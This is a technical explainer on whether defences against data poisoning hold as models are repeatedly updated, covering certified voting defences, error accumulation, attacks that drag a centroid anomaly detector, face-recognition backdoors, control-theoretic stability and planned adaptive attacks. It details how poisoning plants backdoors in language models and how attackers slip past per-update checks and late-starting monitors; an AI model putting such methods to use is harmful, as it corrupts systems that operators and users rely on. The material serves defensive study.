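# Do Defences Against Poisoned Data Keep Working as a Model Is Updated? Composability and Resilience on Adversarial Data Streams

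## What it means for a defence to hold over many updates

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data from which a machine-learning model learns. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a reference work by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues from the US standards institute NIST, traces it back to attacks on programs that learned to recognise computer worms (2006) and spam (2008). Most defences protect a model that learns once, from a fixed data set. But many models in use keep changing. A spam filter learns again from this week's mail, a shop's recommender from today's clicks, and a chatbot from its users' ratings, and outsiders supply some of that data. A defence that works at one update may not work at the next, when it has to protect a model that the last round of data has already changed.

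### Batches, streams and updates

In the batch setting, someone collects a data set and trains a model on it once. In a data stream, data arrive over time and the model changes repeatedly in response. Each change is called an update, or round, whether it is a small adjustment or a complete retraining.

The smallest kind of update uses a single example. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, write it as θ(t+1) = f(θ(t), z(t)), so the next model depends only on the current model θ(t) and the new data point z(t). Often f is a gradient step, which slightly adjusts the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) in the direction that lowers its error on that point. Continual learning updates the model on larger units called tasks, each with its own data set and training run. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, analyse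 a version in which the learner minimises its error on the new task plus a penalty for moving away from the previous model.

Periodic retraining trains a new model from scratch each time. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi (2023) simulate this with a news headline classifier that is retrained every month on headlines from earlier months. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller data set, such as users' judgements of a chatbot's answers. The chatbot case motivates *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025).

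The kind of update determines where old poison survives. When a learner trains on one example at a time and discards each one, the poison survives only in its parameters, so cleaning a database can't remove it. Retraining from scratch carries poison forward only through the archived data, so removing the poisoned records makes the next model clean. Fine-tuning on a growing set of feedback can carry it forward through both the parameters and the stored data.

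### Attackers and their budgets

Poisoning means adding or altering training data in order to change what the model learns. The attacker may simply want the model to perform worse, or may want to plant a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase or a small patch of pixels. A model with a backdoor can pass every ordinary test. Evasion instead alters an input to a trained model so that the model makes a mistake. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by whether they happen during training or after deployment, and point out that a backdoor needs access at both stages, since someone must plant the behaviour and later show the trigger. On a data stream these stages can overlap, because inputs the model receives after deployment may later be used to train it.

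No defence works against an attacker who supplies all the data, so every guarantee assumes a limit on how much data the attacker can poison. Bose and colleagues set this limit as a share, assuming that each arriving data point is poisoned with a fixed probability ε. Other researchers limit the number of poisoned samples. The two limits are equivalent for a data set of fixed size, but a fixed share allows more poisoned samples as the data set grows. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens (word fragments) and found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs hardly changed. The share of poisoned data needed for the largest training set was therefore roughly a fortieth of the share needed for the smallest.

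That matters for streams. A filter that keeps poison below 0.1 per cent of each month's million new documents still lets in up to 1,000 a month and 12,000 a year. If the count decides the outcome, the yearly figure is the one to worry about. (This is an extrapolation: Souly and colleagues poisoned single training runs, not a long succession of them.)

A budget can also limit how far the attacker changes each point. Zhang and colleagues penalise their attacker by an amount that can grow with the distance between the original data point and the altered one, and Hu and Duan cap the expected squared size of the change to a task's data. Wang and Feizi argue that an attacker who can post one bad page can usually post many more, so they limit time and leave the number of samples unlimited. An attack's duration is the time from its first poisoned sample to its last, and its earliness is the time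 from its first poisoned sample to the end of data collection. If collection closes at the end of June, an attack that lasts all of March has a duration of one month and an earliness of four months. This budget relies on timestamps that the attacker cannot forge.

Hu and Duan worked out how these limits interact in continual learning when every clean task comes from the same distribution. If the attacker can touch only a finite number of tasks, however long the stream runs, a suitable defence still brings the learner to the best available model, even with no limit on the size of each attack. If the attacker touches a constant proportion of all tasks, the learner can tolerate bounded noise that averages out to zero. But if the bounded changes lean one way, then for some problems no penalty-type defence can guarantee convergence, because a steady push looks statistically like a real change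 in the world. A time-coupled attack exploits this by pushing in the same direction round after round, with steps that each pass every check. An anomaly detector that retrains on whatever it last accepted as normal can drift in this way.

Guarantees also depend on what the attacker sees. An oblivious adversary (called "static" in some papers) fixes all the bad data in advance. An adaptive (or "dynamic") adversary watches how the learner responds before choosing the next bad data. Zhang and colleagues also describe an attacker in between, called clairvoyant, who acts step by step but already knows all the data to come. A certificate is a computed or proved upper limit on the harm that any attack of a stated kind can do. According to Bose and colleagues, the earlier certificates they knew of, including Wang and Feizi's, covered only attackers who do not react to the learner.

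Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, prove that an algorithm which withstands oblivious corruption can also withstand adaptive corruption if it collects polynomially more samples and runs on a random subsample of them. The distinction still matters on a stream, where the main concern is an attacker who reacts to one model after another. The theorem does not cover that attacker, because its "adaptive" attacker reads the sample and then corrupts it only once.

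### What a batch guarantee says

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives a clear batch guarantee. The method splits the training set into k parts with a hash function, a fixed rule that assigns each sample to a part based only on that sample. It trains a separate classifier on each part, and the k classifiers vote. Adding or removing one sample changes only one part, so it changes at most one vote.

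Suppose 50 classifiers vote on a picture, and 30 choose "cat", 15 "dog" and 5 something else. If seven votes switch from cat to dog, cat still wins 23 to 22, so seven insertions or removals cannot change the answer. An altered sample counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the method certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions or removals. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs, it certified at least half against nine.

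For a training set T and an input x, let c be the winner of the vote and ρ(x) half its lead, rounded down, with an adjustment for ties. By the theorem, c is still the winner for x under any poisoned training set U that differs from T by at most ρ(x) samples.

"Any" covers every U within the budget, however cleverly the attacker chose it. The rest of the guarantee is narrower. It applies to one input x at a time, whereas some other defences guarantee average accuracy but nothing about particular inputs. "Still c" means only that the prediction stays the same, even if it was wrong to begin with. T is also fixed, so the theorem only compares training on two versions of one data set.

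When new data arrives a month later, the operator can apply the theorem again, but has to decide what T now stands for. If T is the larger archive as it would be without any poison, the budget must cover everything the attacker has inserted since the beginning, and seven samples a month add up to 84 in a year. If T is the archive as it stands, old poison included, the theorem shows only that this month's attack cannot change a prediction that earlier attacks may already have changed. The problem is worse if the operator saves money by starting all k classifiers from one shared model trained on earlier data, because old poison can then affect every vote at once.

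Newer certificates still assume a fixed total budget of K poisoned samples. For example, *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies the voting method to a language model's choice of each token and certifies whole groups of test inputs together.

### Composability over time, and resilience

A defence is composable over time if its guarantee for each update implies a useful guarantee for the whole sequence. A system is resilient if the harm from an attack stays bounded and fades once the attack stops. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines resilience more loosely, as "the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event", and *Position* (Dai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) uses "adversarial resilience" to mean quick recovery from new kinds of evasion.

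A system can have one of these properties and lack the other. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, certify a region of parameter space in which every model meets a stated requirement, for instance 90 per cent accuracy on an earlier task. Whenever an update takes the parameters outside the region, the method moves them back to the nearest point inside. This works for any new data whatever, poisoned or clean. Since the ten-thousandth model lies in the same region as the first, the guarantee composes, apart from a small probability of failure that comes from checking the requirement on a finite sample. (It covers old tasks only. An attacker may have written the new data, so no one could promise that the model learns anything good from them.)

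But nothing pulls the model back towards its starting point. An attacker can push it to the edge of the region, where it may be as bad as the requirement allows, and it can stay there long after the attack ends.

Conversely, a system can be resilient even though its guarantee for each update does not compose. A spam filter might update every hour, with a check that stops any single update from moving its threshold by more than 0.01, and its operator might restore a trusted copy every Sunday night. An attacker who pushes the threshold in the same direction all week can move it by 1.68. If a shift of 0.5 is enough to let most spam through, the hourly check does not protect the filter over the week. But the shift never exceeds 1.68, and the first Sunday restore after the attacker stops removes it.

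Sharma, Agbozo and colleagues (2026), in *Landseer*, use "composability" in another sense, to mean combining defences against different risks, such as poisoning, evasion and leaks of private data, in one model. They ask whether the tools fit together as software and whether one weakens another, and in tests of 700 combinations they found that even the order of the defences can matter. *Amulet* (2025), a software library for assessing such interactions, gives the example of adversarial training, which defends against evasion but can leave a model more exposed to privacy attacks. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (2024) offers a flowchart for predicting these conflicts. All three consider one model at one moment, whereas composition over time concerns the same defence applied at update after update. Defences that work well together at first may still let harm build up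 over many updates.

### How harm carries over

Let e(t) be the harm after t updates, in some fixed unit. A simple recursion then describes how small permitted errors accumulate:

e(t+1) ≤ L·e(t) + b

Here b is the most harm an attacker can add in one update, and L measures how much of the old harm carries over into the new model. In this example, b = 0.01, the starting model is clean, and the attacker adds the maximum harm in every update.

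| L | Harm after 10 updates | After 100 | After 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1.01 | 0.105 | 1.7 | about 21,000 |

With L = 0.9, the harm never exceeds b/(1 − L) = 0.1, the level at which each update removes as much harm as it adds. With L = 1, earlier harm does not fade, so the total is the sum of the harm added by each update. With L = 1.01, earlier harm grows by 1% at each update, so the total compounds.

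The cases differ just as much after the attacker leaves and b drops to zero. At L = 0.9, about a tenth of the harm remains after 22 updates. At L = 1, all of it remains. At L = 1.01, it keeps growing without further attack, doubling about every 70 updates. An L below 1 therefore gives resilience, but the guarantee also composes only if the ceiling is low enough to be acceptable, and at L = 0.999 the ceiling is 10. The three values in the column for ten updates are so close together that a ten-round experiment could easily fail to distinguish a harmless system from a disastrous one.

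The recursion is adapted from *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015), which studies how much a model depends on any single training example. The paper compares two copies of a learner that start from the same point and receive nearly the same data, and tracks the distance between their parameters. When both copies get the same example, an update multiplies the distance by at most L. When the examples differ, each copy may also move by a full step of its own, which adds at most b, twice the largest possible step. Treating one copy as clean and the other as poisoned gives the recursion above.

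In their analysis, L depends on the step size α and on the shape of the loss, the function that scores the model's errors. If the loss is merely smooth, meaning that its slope changes at a rate of at most β, L is only guaranteed to be at most 1 + αβ. If the loss is also convex, meaning that it never curves downward, L is at most 1 for small enough steps. If it curves upward everywhere at a rate of at least γ, L drops to 1 − αβγ/(β + γ), again for small steps. The update is then a contraction, which means it shrinks the distance between two models trained on the same new data. Neural networks generally have losses that are not convex, so only the 1 + αβ bound applies to them. Because this is an upper bound, a network may well forget its poison anyway, but the bound can't be used to prove that it will.

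Bose and colleagues use a running average as their example. Suppose the learner moves a tenth of the way towards each new data point, so that the new estimate is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the point. If the attacker can shift every point by up to 0.1, then L = 0.9 and b = 0.01, and the poisoned estimate never strays more than 0.1 from the clean one. Regularisation, here a pull towards zero at every update, lowers L further. With a pull of strength 0.5, L becomes 0.85 and the limit falls to about 0.067, but the estimate then settles at two-thirds of the true average even when nobody attacks. Even without the pull, a low L has a drawback, because the learner forgets clean data as fast as it forgets poison.

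A real learner need not have a single L and a single b. A batch guarantee gives, at best, the value of b for an update that starts from a clean model. On a stream, the attacker can choose the next poison after the model has already shifted, when the same check may let more through. How harm is measured also matters, because two networks with very similar parameters can differ in whether they contain a backdoor. Still, most of the evidence about defences on streams bears, directly or indirectly, on how much harm an update can let in (b) and how much of it stays (L).

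That evidence varies widely in kind. Mathematicians can calculate the harm exactly for a few simple learners, but hardly anyone deploys them. Control theory, the engineering study of systems with feedback, gives conditions under which disturbances die out, but applying them requires a mathematical description of how the system changes over time. Proofs about many rounds cover all attacks within a stated budget, but only those. Experiments can test the large networks that proofs mostly cannot cover, but they show only what particular attacks did over a particular number of updates, and a better attack may do more harm. Vassilev and colleagues note that many of the field's defences rest on this kind of evidence. Reports from deployed systems have the realism that the other kinds lack, but they seldom include a clean copy of the model for comparison, and nobody can measure e(t) without one.

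## An anomaly detector that can be analysed exactly

One simple anomaly detector keeps the average of past data and flags anything too far from it. It is simple enough that one can work out by hand how far an attacker can shift that average over many updates. Several network intrusion detection systems have used such detectors. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, proved how one behaves when an attacker supplies some of its training data. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner*, credit the first analysis to Nelson's 2005 thesis and a 2006 paper by Nelson and Joseph.

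### A filter that moves

The detector treats each item, such as a request to a web server, as a point in a space with many dimensions. It first computes the mean of n points known to be harmless. It then accepts any new point within a fixed distance r of the mean and raises an alarm for any other. Only accepted points change the mean, so the accepted region is a sphere of constant size whose centre moves as the mean changes.

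The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular point A outside the sphere, for instance a request that takes over the server. The detector would reject A at first, but it will accept a point just inside the sphere on the side facing A. That point pulls the mean, and the sphere with it, slightly towards A, so the next point can lie a little further out. After enough of these points the detector accepts A, even though every check has worked as intended. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker always knows where the mean is, which makes this an adaptive adversary. The attacker can add points but can't alter stored ones.

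They measure progress by the relative displacement

D = (c(i) − c(0)) · a / r

where c(0) is the original mean, c(i) is the mean after i new points, and a is an arrow of length one pointing from c(0) towards A. The product with a picks out the part of the movement that helps the attacker, and dividing by r expresses it in radii. If A starts four radii from the mean, the attacker needs D = 3, because the sphere itself covers the last radius.

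### When the attacker sends everything

Suppose first that the detector keeps all its data and that every new point comes from the attacker. The k-th attack point becomes one of n + k points, so it moves the mean by 1/(n + k) of the distance between them. That distance can't exceed r, or the detector would reject the point. The best attack puts each point on the edge of the sphere, directly towards A, and gains 1/(n + k) radii. After i points,

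D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

because the sum is smaller than the area under the curve 1/x between n and n + i. Turned around, the attacker needs at least n(e^D − 1) points. With n = 1,000, moving the mean three radii takes about 19,100 points, and moving it four takes about 53,600.

The attacker needs more points when the detector is retrained less often. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, considers a detector that retrains only T times and an attacker who chooses how many points go into each batch. To move the mean by D radii, the attacker needs at least n(1 − D/T)^(−T) − n points. Moving it three radii takes about 34,400 points over ten retrainings and 255,000 over four. Three retrainings are not enough, because no batch, however large, can move the mean by a full radius.

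Many detectors can't afford to remember everything equally, though, because ordinary traffic changes with the time of day and the software in use. Suppose the detector's memory has a fixed size n, so that something old must go whenever a new point comes in. In the simplest version the new point replaces a copy of the current mean:

c(i+1) = c(i) + (x − c(i))/n

A new point now always has a weight of 1/n, however long the detector has been running. The attacker gains 1/n radii with each point, so D = i/n, and three radii take only 3,000 points. This is the case L = 1 in the error recursion, even though a running average forgets old data, because the limit on the attacker's points moves along with the mean.

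Kloft and Laskov also considered three other ways to make room for a new point, including dropping a random point, which gives the same D = i/n on average. They treat dropping the oldest point as a similar case, but a direct calculation shows that it lets the attacker move the sphere faster. Each new point lies at the edge of a sphere that has already moved, while the point it replaces lies far behind. With n = 1,000, the attacker then needs only about 1,670 points to move the sphere by three radii.

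Dropping the stored point nearest to the new one looks more promising, because it preserves the variety of the data. A new point can then move the mean only by its distance from its nearest neighbour, divided by n. To attack this rule, Kloft and Laskov found the most damaging position that would make the detector drop each stored point, then used the most damaging of these. They simulated 500 such attack points against a memory of 100. The displacement still grew linearly, and faster in spaces with more dimensions. With few dimensions the rule did about as well as keeping everything, but with many it did worse than the simple running average. A rough argument in Kloft and Laskov's 2010 preprint suggests that this is because even the nearest neighbour is far away in high dimensions. If 100 equal cells fill the sphere, one around each stored point, the radius of a cell is about 0.1r in two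 dimensions but 0.95r in a hundred.

### What forgetting costs

The weight of a new point determines how fast an attacker can drag the mean and how fast the detector adapts to honest change. Suppose all traffic is honest and its true mean shifts a short distance permanently. A detector that keeps every point and starts with 1,000 needs 9,000 new ones to cover 90 per cent of the shift. If it already holds 100,000 points, it needs 900,000 new ones. A running average with n = 1,000 needs about 2,300, however long it has been running.

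Nelson concedes that the result for the detector that never forgets has this weakness, because the detector becomes less able to adapt as it accumulates data. Kloft and Laskov suggest a large window as a compromise. But multiplying the window size n by ten slows both the attack and honest adaptation by a factor of ten. As long as the attacker supplies all the data, no window size avoids this trade-off.

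### When honest data keeps arriving

The picture changes if the attacker supplies only a share v of the new points. Assume that honest points still average c(0) and that the detector accepts all of them. An attack point raises D by 1/n, as before. An honest point lowers it by D/n on average, because it pulls the mean back towards the start, and the pull grows with the distance. The expected change per arrival is therefore

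(v − (1 − v)D)/n

which reaches zero at D = v/(1 − v). Expected displacement rises towards this value and never passes it. With v = 0.1 the limit is 0.11 radii, and with n = 1,000 the mean gets halfway there after about 770 arrivals, honest ones included. If the attack then stops, the remaining displacement halves with every 690 or so honest points. So this detector is resilient, and its guarantee also composes, provided that 0.11 radii is a tolerable error.

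The table shows what an attacker needs for each of three displacements when n = 1,000. The middle columns assume that the attacker sends all the data, and the last column gives the share the attacker must send when honest data arrives too.

| Displacement | Points, all data kept | Points, running average | Share of traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.18 radii | 197 | 180 | 15% |
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 | 50% |
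| 3 radii | 19,086 | 3,000 | 75% |

The limit v/(1 − v) does not depend on n, so a longer memory delays the attacker but doesn't change where the mean ends up. The same calculation gives the same limit for a detector that keeps all its data.

However, this limit applies only to the average displacement. For n = 1,000 and v = 0.1, Kloft and Laskov's bound on the variance implies that the displacement eventually has a standard deviation of at most about 0.025 radii. The displacement will sometimes exceed 0.11, and on a long stream the attacker can keep trying A until it does, so an operator would want some margin.

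The assumption that the detector accepts every honest point is also too optimistic. As the sphere moves, honest points on the far side start to fall outside it, so less honest data pulls the mean back. Once the sphere has moved more than two radii, it no longer overlaps its original position, so the detector rejects all honest traffic and can't recover by itself.

Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to monitor false alarms, meaning honest points that the detector rejects. If their share exceeds a limit α, the operator restores the original mean. Expected displacement then stays below

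(v + α(1 − v)) / ((1 − v)(1 − α))

For v = 0.1 and α = 0.005 this is 0.117 radii, barely more than before. The alarm limit ensures that enough honest data keeps getting in for the ceiling to hold, but it does not lower the ceiling.

### Tests on web traffic

To test the theory, Kloft and Laskov recorded 145,069 requests to a research institute's web servers over ten days and drew a sample of 2,950. The attacks were 69 examples of 20 real exploits, which are inputs that make a vulnerable program run harmful code. They described each request by the three-byte sequences it contained.

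In the first test, the attacker had full control, and the detector stored 250 points and used the nearest-neighbour rule. The attacker had to overwrite between 2 and 35 per cent of those points, depending on the exploit, which always took fewer than 90 requests. The mean moved at about half the theoretical speed for a running average, partly because not every point in the space corresponds to a valid request.

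So few requests were enough because the exploits were close to normal traffic. In a second set-up, with 1,000 training requests, the exploits lay only 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside the sphere. At these distances the two columns of point counts in the table hardly differ, so the exponential protection from keeping all data has almost no effect. The outcome depends instead on the attacker's share of the traffic. Setting v/(1 − v) equal to each distance gives critical shares between 5.5 and 15.2 per cent.

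The results of simulated attacks on a running average were close to these predictions. For the most distant exploit, the critical share was 15.2 per cent, and the attack failed at 14 per cent and succeeded at 16. For the nearest, it was 5.5 per cent, and the attack failed at 4.5 per cent and succeeded at 6. Kloft and Laskov argue that such a share would be very hard to generate on a busy site. On a quiet site, it might take a few hundred requests a day.

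They also set an alarm limit of 0.5 per cent after watching how the detector's false-alarm rate, initially 0.1 per cent, rose under attack. This limit was low enough to be useful without constantly halting the updates.

### What the proofs assume

All these results assume that the initial mean, c(0), was computed from clean data. If the first n points already contain poison, D measures the distance from a corrupted mean, and restoring c(0) also restores the effect of that poison.

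The limits for a partial attacker also hold only if honest points are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. This is the most awkward assumption, since the detector forgets old data because traffic changes. When honest traffic shifts, its new mean pulls the detector away from c(0), as it should, and the attacker can add to the movement. Honest change can also trigger the false-alarm limit, and the operator then returns to an outdated mean.

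The limit also assumes that each arrival comes from the attacker with probability v, independently of the others, which makes long unbroken runs of attack points very rare. A real attacker might send 10 per cent of a day's 10,000 requests in one burst at night. Those 1,000 points would move a running average with n = 1,000 by a full radius, nine times the supposed limit. An operator who relies on the limit has to cap the attacker's share of arrivals over periods much shorter than the detector's memory.

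The theorem with the false-alarm limit covers only an attacker who takes the largest possible step each time. It doesn't rule out that a more patient attacker who plans around the alarm could do better.

### From a mean to other learners

Even so, the full-control results show that a filter can classify every point correctly by its own rule and still fail over many updates. Any proof that such a filter gives long-run protection therefore needs further assumptions. The reassuring results are harder to generalise because they depend on two features of a mean: one accepted point can move it by at most r/n, and honest data pulls it back harder the further it has moved, an effect that control theory studies as feedback. A neural network trained by gradient steps need not have either feature.

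Face recognition is an intermediate case. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) studies a system in which a neural network turns photographs into points, and a simple classifier compares each new point with a stored set for the phone's owner. The network stays fixed, but the system adds every accepted photograph to the set. The simulated attacker wears printed glasses, remade at each step, that bring the attacker's face close enough to the owner's for the system to accept it. The attack succeeds when the system accepts at least half of the attacker's photographs without glasses.

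When FaceNet, one of the networks, was used with a plain mean of all stored points, 9 per cent of attacks succeeded after three accepted photographs and 77 per cent after ten. When recent photographs counted for more, the figures rose to 55 and 95 per cent. Forgetting therefore helped the attacker here too, even though the points came from a deep network. The attacks were quick largely because each owner started with only ten stored photographs, so n was small.

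The false-alarm check transferred less well. The system still accepted the owner almost as often as before, so the false-alarm rate barely changed, and a phone has no separate set of verified photographs on which to measure it. Lovisotto and colleagues instead compared the directions in which successive photographs lay from the owner's mean, since poisoned ones all lie towards the attacker. This check caught more than 99 per cent of attacks by the second poisoned photograph. With FaceNet, it also flagged about 8 per cent of legitimate updates, and more when owners wore glasses, because glasses also shift the points in a consistent direction. The attackers in this test did not vary their direction to avoid the check.

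## What control theory says about feedback and stability

Honest data exerts a restoring force on a detector's mean. Control engineers study such forces in aircraft, power grids and chemical plants, and much of their mathematics also applies to learners. They would treat the model's parameters θ(t) as the state of a system, the arriving data as its input, and the attacker's contribution as a disturbance, like a gust of wind on an aircraft. They would ask how far a disturbance of limited size can push the state, and whether the state returns afterwards.

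### Bounded disturbances

Suppose that a learner fed only clean data would settle at some parameters θ*. The learner is input-to-state stable if

|θ(t) − θ*| ≤ F(|θ(0) − θ*|, t) + G(w)

where w is the size of the largest disturbance so far. F depends on how far from θ* the learner started, and it shrinks to zero as t grows. G is zero when there is no disturbance and rises with w. A bounded disturbance therefore causes only a bounded deviation. When the attack stops, one can restart the clock at that moment. From then on w is zero, only F remains, and the deviation fades.

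The error recursion e(t+1) ≤ L·e(t) + b is a special case of input-to-state stability when L is below 1, with F equal to L^t times the initial distance and G equal to b/(1 − L). Input-to-state stability is weaker than contraction because the learner has to return to one particular point, but two models far from that point can move apart for a while on the way.

*Perturbed Gradient Descent Algorithms are Small-Disturbance Input-to-State Stable* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this property for gradient descent. The paper adds an error to the gradient at every step and mentions malicious attacks as one possible cause. Poisoned data fits this description. If no example can contribute a gradient longer than 1, and 5 per cent of each batch is poison, the error in the average gradient is at most 0.1, because a poisoned example can at worst replace a gradient of length 1 with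 its opposite, a change of length 2.

Their condition is that wherever the loss exceeds its minimum, its slope is at least a(excess), where a is a function that increases with the excess. If the error never exceeds w, and w is less than half the largest value a can take, then gradient descent with small enough steps reduces the excess to about the level at which a equals 2w. The loss need not be convex, but it must have a single minimum and no other flat spots.

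A loss that flattens out far from its minimum shows why the slope has to keep up. With a step size of 1, gradient descent on log(1 + θ²) gives

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − 2θ(t)/(1 + θ(t)²) + w(t)

Without a disturbance, θ returns to zero from any starting point. If an attacker adds a constant 0.1 at every step, a learner starting at θ = 10 still recovers to about 0.05. But at θ = 25 the restoring force is only 0.08, less than the attacker's push, so θ keeps growing. An attacker who makes one large change to the model can therefore keep moving it away with small pushes. The learner would recover from any attack that ended, but there is no limit to the harm while the attack continues.

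### Loops and their gains

On a data stream, unlike in the cases so far, the size of the disturbance often depends on the state. A model that has shifted may let in worse data, which shifts it further. A microphone near its loudspeaker creates the same kind of loop, and the loudspeaker howls if a sound comes back round the loop louder than it started.

The gain of each part of a feedback loop is the most by which it can multiply a change that enters it. Under the small-gain condition, a loop is stable if the product of the gains around it is below 1. If that product is g, an initial change d returns as at most g·d, then g²·d, and so on, so the total is at most d/(1 − g). The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a loop that fails it can still be stable when the returning change opposes the original one, as in a thermostat.

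A data filter that follows the model creates a feedback loop, which lets an attacker shift the model further. Suppose a learner estimates a mean from data whose honest part averages zero, and the attacker supplies a share v of the points. If a fixed filter accepts anything within a distance r of zero, the attacker does best by placing every point at r, which shifts the long-run mean to v·r. A moving filter, like the centroid detector's, accepts anything within r of the current mean, which raises the largest long-run shift to v·r/(1 − v). When the mean shifts, the moving filter lets the attacker move its points by the same amount, a gain of 1, and the learner adds a share v of that movement back to the mean. The loop gain is therefore v, which multiplies the fixed filter's shift by 1/(1 − v).

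The filter's centre could also follow the mean only part of the way, moving nine-tenths as far from a trusted starting point as the mean does. The loop gain is then 0.9v, and the limit is v·r/(1 − 0.9v).

| Attacker's share of the data | Fixed filter | Filter that follows nine-tenths of the way | Filter that follows fully |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.10 r | 0.11 r | 0.11 r |
| 50% | 0.50 r | 0.91 r | 1 r |
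| 90% | 0.90 r | 4.7 r | 9 r |
| 100% | 1 r | 10 r | no limit |

At a low share, following the model costs almost nothing. At a high share it removes the protection, and when the attacker sends everything, the fully moving filter sets no limit at all. (The larger figures for the moving filters are too optimistic, because a filter that has moved that far also rejects honest data.)

The fixed filter has the opposite weakness, since it would indefinitely reject honest data that had permanently moved by three radii. If the move were gradual, the partial follower would end up 0.3 r from the new honest mean and keep accepting most of the honest data. A small amount of anchoring to a trusted point therefore keeps the worst case finite and only modestly reduces adaptability.

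### When a model changes its own data

A feedback loop can arise without any filter or attacker. If a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely, and the bank then retrains its model on the result. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which repeated retraining converges in such cases.

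They assume that each model θ produces its own distribution of data, and that changing the parameters by one unit shifts this distribution by at most s. (They measure the shift by the earth mover's distance, the average distance one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.) At each round the learner finds the parameters with the lowest loss on the data that the previous model produced. If the loss curves upward at a rate of at least γ, and its slope changes at a rate of at most β as the parameters or the data change, then one round multiplies the distance between any two models by at most

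s·β/γ

Retraining converges to a single stable model under the small-gain condition s·β/γ < 1, where s is the gain of the world's response to the model and β/γ is the gain of the learner's response to the data.

In one of their examples, the learner predicts flips of a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction itself. Retraining follows θ(t+1) = μ + s·θ(t), so it converges to μ/(1 − s), which is about 0.27 when μ = 0.2 and s = 0.25. The model with the lowest loss, counting its own effect on the coin, has θ = 0.4, because stronger predictions make this coin easier to predict. Retraining can therefore converge to a model some distance from the best one.

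Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the assumptions is violated. If the loss is a straight line instead of a curve, the model can jump between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly the data responds to it. In another example, the model alternates between 0 and 1 because the outcome flips whenever the prediction crosses one half. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that such jumps are common in practice, since people often act on whether a prediction passes a threshold. A data filter also uses a threshold to accept or reject points. When honest data is spread smoothly around the threshold, moving it slightly changes little, but an attacker can place many points just outside it so that even a tiny shift lets many of them in at once.

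*The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026), which studies several learners that influence one another's data, gives a bound on how far poison can push a loop that would otherwise converge. If each retrained model misses its intended position by at most η, and each round would multiply distances by α < 1 without these errors, then in the long run the models stay within η/(1 − α) of their equilibrium. If the errors shrink to zero, the models converge to it. For a single learner, η is at most the error in the average gradient divided by the curvature. For example, poison that changes the gradient by at most 0.1, on a loss with curvature 0.5, shifts each retrained model by at most 0.2. With α = 0.5, the long-run deviation is at most 0.4, twice the bound for a single retraining.

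When the feedback is too strong for the theorem to apply, older data can help. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) cites similar findings for models trained on their own generated text, where fresh or accumulated real data can prevent degeneration. However, reusing archived data also means that the model retrains on any poisoned data in the archive at every round.

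### The attacker as a controller

An adaptive attacker can use the same mathematics, because choosing the best sequence of poisoned points is an optimal control problem. Zhang and colleagues set it up as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty. The state consists of the current model and the data point that has just arrived, and the attacker's action is the altered point that replaces it. Each step carries a penalty, which is the sum of how far the model is from the attacker's target and how much the attacker changed the point. The attacker tries to minimise the total penalty, with later penalties counting for less.

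The attacker's best plan depends on future data, which the attacker cannot see. Zhang and colleagues therefore use model predictive control, a method common in the car and petrochemical industries. The attacker estimates the data distribution from the points seen so far, plans the next 20 to 100 steps against simulated data, carries out only the first step, then plans again.

In one test, the honest data formed two clusters centred at −1 and 1, and the attacker wanted the learner to place the centres at −3 and 3. The attacker's total score over 500 points, where lower is better, was 3,643 with no attack and 3,372 with a greedy attack that minimised only the current step's score. An attacker who planned ahead scored 1,265, close to the 1,256 achieved by one who knew all the data in advance. On ten real data sets, the planner again matched the attacker who knew all the data wherever it could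 look 80 steps ahead, though it needed up to 24 hours of computing for 300 attack steps.

The planned attacks made large changes early, despite a high immediate penalty, and then used small ones to hold the model near the target. A defence tested only against attackers who maximise immediate damage could therefore look much safer than it is. A monitor that starts after the first few dozen updates may record only the small changes.

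Zhang and colleagues also prove that the attacker's loss from not knowing the true distribution shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of points observed. Their general bound is so loose that, with the discount used in the experiments, it is useful only when the estimated distribution is within about 1 per cent of the true one. The experiments are better evidence that an attacker's ignorance of future data gives the learner very little protection.

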